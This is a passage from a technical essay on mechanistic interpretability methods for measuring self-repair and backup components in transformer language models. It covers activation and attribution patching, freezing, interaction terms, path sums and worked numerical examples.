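An invented example shows what the steps add. An attention head, the source, raises the answer's logit by 1.0. Two later components are counterweights: A writes −0.5 in response to the source, and then B writes −0.2. Removing the source removes all three contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. The thermostat formula turns this into an apparent loop gain:

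L = 1.0/0.3 − 1 = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3

At least three mechanisms would give these numbers:

- **Source-following.** A and B respond to a signal that only the source carries, A with −0.5 times its size and B with −0.2 times.
- **State-correcting.** Each counterweight removes a fixed share of whatever answer signal it finds in the stream. A removes half of the 1.0, and B removes 40% of the 0.5 that is left.
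- **Loop.** A and B both sense the final output and act back on it. One forward pass cannot contain this mechanism, but it is the only one that has a loop gain.

The mechanisms differ once the experimenter freezes a counterweight or adds an answer signal of 1.0 from elsewhere. The table gives the size of the resulting change in the logit:

| Intervention | Source-following | State-correcting | Loop |
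|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Remove the source, A frozen | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remove the source, B frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Add 1.0 before A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Add 1.0 between A and B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Add 1.0 after B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

### Choosing inputs and doses

The choice of inputs in step 1 determines which signal the experiment varies. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads with their outputs on a second sentence, a procedure called activation patching. When the second sentence contained three unrelated names, several heads that help detect the repeated name ranked among the 26 most important. When it contained the first sentence's two names exchanged, four of these heads dropped out of the top 26. Both the original and the exchanged sentence repeat a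 name, so patching changes the outputs of heads that detect the repetition very little. An experimenter should therefore choose pairs that differ in the signal under study, since the results provide little information about signals the two sentences share.

In step 2, strengthening the source is as informative as weakening it. If the example is linear, strengthening the source by half raises the logit by 0.15, and weakening it by half lowers the logit by 0.15. A backup that only compensates for weakening would not respond to the strengthening, and the logit would rise by the full 0.5. Doses of both signs also separate the slope from the curvature. Suppose strengthening raises the logit by 0.175 and weakening lowers it by 0.125. Half the difference between these signed changes is 0.15, which is the linear part, and their average is 0.025, which is the curved part.

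### How far to trust a straight line

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) added vectors of varying size to the residual stream of GPT-2 models completing "The capital of Spain is". At one position in layer 7, the lead of "Madrid" over "London" mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line as the vector size changed. Adding two vectors together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. The response was no longer linear for large vectors, and for very small ones the effect was too close to zero for a relative error to mean much. Some other positions gave strongly curved responses, so a range of vector sizes that is safe at one position may not be safe at another.

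To save time, many researchers rely on this straight-line approximation through attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all components at once from the model's gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these estimates with measured effects in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects. It was 15% to 22% for completing sentences with the right name and 42% to 69% for recalling facts. The name task disturbed the input with exchanged names and the fact task with random words, so the size of the disturbance may explain part of the gap.

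The component being changed contributed little of the error. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own response, and almost unrelated to it, so an experimenter cannot tell from a component alone whether its effect will be linear. Adding a term for the network's curvature reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B on a task about years. The same correction increased the error from 22% to 47% for Pythia-410M on the name task, where the disturbance was too large for it. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%.

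Other papers also report inaccurate estimates. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) averaged the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one. In exact arithmetic this should remove the whole error, but it removed only about 26%. The model ran in a 16-bit number format, so rounding may explain some of the remaining error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089). The kind of perturbation with the largest positive estimated effect had a negative measured effect.

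Gradient estimates are still useful for choosing what to measure. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the estimates' errors for many components share a sign on a single prompt. They measured a sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recurred across prompts, and on factual recall, corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. But all of these estimates start from the intact model, where the gradient for a dormant backup can be zero.

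### Freezing and adding up

Step 3 freezes every later head, every later MLP and the final scale factor at their original values. Only the source's own term can change, so the logit falls by 1.0. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes a related method that freezes the attention patterns and scale factors and replaces the MLPs with simpler substitutes. This makes the direct links between the model's features exactly linear for a given prompt. The method suits measuring the direct effect, but measuring the total effect requires letting the attention patterns change, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond largely by changing where they attend.

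In step 4, a group's share is the extra loss that freezing it causes. If the counterweights follow the source, freezing A increases the loss from 0.3 to 0.8, so A's share is 0.5. B's share is 0.2, and the two add up to the whole repair of 0.7. If the counterweights correct the state, A's share is only 0.3, because B removes more when A is frozen. The shares then add up to 0.5, although A and B wrote the same −0.5 and −0.2 in the original run. A sum less than the whole repair is a sign that one counterweight corrects what another has left.

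To find the missing 0.2, the experimenter allows one counterweight at a time to respond. A alone repairs 0.5 and B alone repairs 0.4, while together they repair 0.7:

interaction = 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2

This interaction arises in a perfectly linear network because A feeds into B. Curvature can also cause interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured those by patching each head in GPT-2 small in two ways. They put its output from the sentence with unrelated names into the original run, and its original output into the run with unrelated names. If the rest of the network responded linearly, the two effects would be the same size. For one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, removing the original output lowered the right name's lead by 0.294 and restoring it raised the lead by 2.575. The interaction is the difference:

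0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281

The head ranks twelfth by removal and first by restoration. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that this interaction is zero when the later network is linear over the range of the experiment. Otherwise it is at most the product of the change in the head's output, the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the later network's greatest curvature. Halving both changes should therefore cut the interaction to about a quarter, whereas an interaction caused by one counterweight feeding another would only halve. Repeating step 5 at half the dose could separate the two causes, although nobody has yet used it for this.

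The size rule may also explain why Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines in the same circuit. They used pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, which are close together. With such pairs, the rankings by removal and by restoration correlated at 0.92 in GPT-2 small. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Interactions between groups can be just as large. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the lead by about 4.8, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which implies an interaction of −2.52. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the lead.

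The same measurements only partly support the list of backup heads. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Other backups did have a larger effect without the name movers, including head 6 in layer 10, whose effect grew by 0.10. That head barely responded to the graded doses used by Ahmad and colleagues. The difference fits the idea that replacing a whole output removes a signal that the graded doses leave in place.

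The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of heads removed at once. If three heads are removed, a fourth can interact with each of them, with each pair, and with all three together, for a total of seven interactions. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in the fourth head's effect after the removal is exactly the sum of these seven. One measurement gives the sum, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel within it.

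*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives an exact formula for the interaction between edits to the weights of two layers. The interaction is the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to s and t, integrated from 0 to 1 in both, where s and t are the fractions of the two edits applied. The paper also derives an upper limit on an attention head's response to a small change at one earlier token, and this limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No one has yet combined such limits across many layers, and the result would probably be loose. In the same model, three of five examples of the name task showed a measurable interaction.

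### Adding up paths in a network without loops

The arithmetic of links is simpler in a forward pass than in a cell because signals travel only towards later layers. Put the source, A, B and the output in order, and let the matrix D hold the direct link from each one to every later one. No link runs backwards, so all the entries on one side of D's diagonal are zero, as are those on the diagonal. Such a matrix is called triangular. The matrix of total responses is

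(I − D)⁻¹ = I + D + D² + D³

where I is the identity matrix. D² adds up the paths with two links and D³ those with three. The sum stops there because no path through four components in a fixed order has more than three links. For the state-correcting version of the example, four paths lead from the source to the output:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Source to output | 1.0 |
| Source to A to output | −0.5 |
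| Source to B to output | −0.4 |
| Source to A to B to output | (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 |

The path through both counterweights contributes the 0.2 that the shares did not account for. With a loop, the sum has infinitely many terms. In the two-protein example, it is 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 − …, which converges to about 0.71.

The blog post *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing* uses the same sum to find the features that most influence a model's output, but it first makes all the links positive. This is reasonable for ranking features but would hide self-repair. Without their signs, the four paths in the example add up to 2.1.

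Some recent models run part of their network twice. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a 24-layer model that can repeat up to twelve of its layers. The user sets the number in advance, so each repetition adds one step to a finite path.

An experimenter can also measure every link directly. Freezing A while changing the source shows what B writes in response to the source alone, which is −0.4 in the state-correcting version and −0.2 in the source-following one. Biologists who use modular response analysis have to calculate such links, but in a language model the calculation can serve as a check. If the sum over the measured links differs from the measured total effect, some responses are nonlinear or the experimenter has missed a path.

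### Does the correction follow the source or the state?

In step 6, the experimenter raises the answer's logit by some means other than the source. If the counterweights respond only to the source, all of the added signal reaches the output. If they correct the state, the fraction that reaches the output depends on how many of them come after the point where the signal enters. It is 0.3 if both do, 0.6 if only B does, and 1.0 if neither does. With a loop, it would be 0.3 wherever the signal enters.

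Within a single forward pass, the apparent loop gain of 2.3 only restates that 30% of the effect remained. There is no loop, because a signal that enters after the last compensating component always arrives in full. Over a longer text, where the model takes its own output as input, a correction could continue to act on later disturbances, and the term "loop gain" might be justified.

The choice of added vector matters because the source's output contains more than the answer. One could split that output into the part that raises the answer's logit and the rest, and inject each separately. A counterweight is correcting the state if it responds to the answer part, and following some other signal from the source if it responds to the rest. McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 small has both kinds. The copy suppression head they studied lowers the logit of any repeated word that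 earlier layers predict, but when they removed only the answer part of the name movers' output, most of the backup heads hardly responded.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez recorded how an added vector had changed the stream by an intermediate layer, then injected that change into a clean run at that layer. Later layers responded much as before at moderate sizes. But copying the complete change cannot show whether the response depends on the source of the change or only on the state of the stream, because the later layers receive the same stream in both runs.

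In the closest published test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced one layer's contribution with a random vector, and most of the damping remained. Each random vector had the same overlap with the rest of the stream as the real contribution, so both changed the stream's length equally and normalisation could not explain a difference in the next layer's response. Most of the damping therefore depends on the state of the stream, not on the particular contribution.

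### Looking for a set point

A component that corrects the state may pull it towards zero, like a passive damper, or towards a target, like a regulator. Both respond to an added signal in the same way, so the experimenter has to plot the full amount that A writes against x, the answer signal in the stream, and find the value of x at which the line crosses zero.

A crossing away from zero does not prove that there is a target, because under the affine law a unit's "own" contribution, which comes from other causes, also shifts the crossing. For example, the strongest counterweight in Qwen crosses zero at a dose of about −1.5 on its fitted line for true statements, and nothing suggests that this level is a target.

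A real set point should also change with the context. The proposed test pushes x up and down in two groups of prompts that call for different levels of x. In a regulated system, later layers would bring x back towards a different level in each group. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's comparison of well-fitting and badly fitting contexts is the nearest published experiment, and it found almost no dependence on context. Before trusting a negative result from the new test, the experimenter should build an artificial regulator into the model and confirm that the test detects it.

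### Predicting new interventions

Predictions that combine interventions test the mechanism best. All three versions of the example predict the same result when only the source is changed, whatever the dose. But if the experimenter strengthens the source by half while A is frozen, the source-following version predicts a rise of 0.4 and the state-correcting version predicts a rise of 0.3. These predictions use only numbers from the earlier steps, so the experimenter can write down the prediction, and the size of error that would refute it, before running the model.

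Ahmad and colleagues predicted responses to new doses. They also disturbed the four models in a different way, with a learned change to the strengths of certain directions in the weights, and the same units responded. Predicting the size of those responses in advance would be a stronger test.

Models compiled from hand-written programs have known mechanisms, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. Success on them would therefore not show that the procedure works on trained networks.

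### Easier and harder than in a living cell

Measurements on a language model repeat almost exactly, which makes very small doses usable. The experimenter can also compare the intact and damaged versions on the same input, and the model does not slowly adapt between measurements. The closed-loop bias formula does not apply to a single pass, because the source's output does not feed back into the source.

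The number of units is a much greater problem. A complete table of responses for the residual stream has one row and one column for every combination of layer, token and dimension. For GPT-2 small with a 100-token input, that is 921,600 rows and 921,600 columns, or about 850 billion entries. Experimenters therefore have to work with groups of units, and opposite responses within a group can cancel. If a group contains a counterweight of −0.5 and a relay of +0.5, freezing the group may change nothing.

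Interventions also create activations that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural activations creates such activations if the experimenter tries enough combinations. Suppose natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from its centre.

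Freezing has a similar effect on a larger scale, because it combines the absence of the source with outputs that the counterweights produce only when the source is present. This matters little for the direct effect, since only the final readout receives the combination. In step 4, other layers receive it too, and part of their response may be due to the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the source.

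*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check for this problem. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural activation, in units of the natural activations' normal spread, and flags distances above 2. That threshold suits activations with one or two dimensions. The distance combines all dimensions, so in a 64-dimensional head, a typical natural activation lies about √64 = 8 units from the average. An experimenter should set the threshold from the distances of natural activations, and check whether leaving out the flagged runs changes the measured shares.
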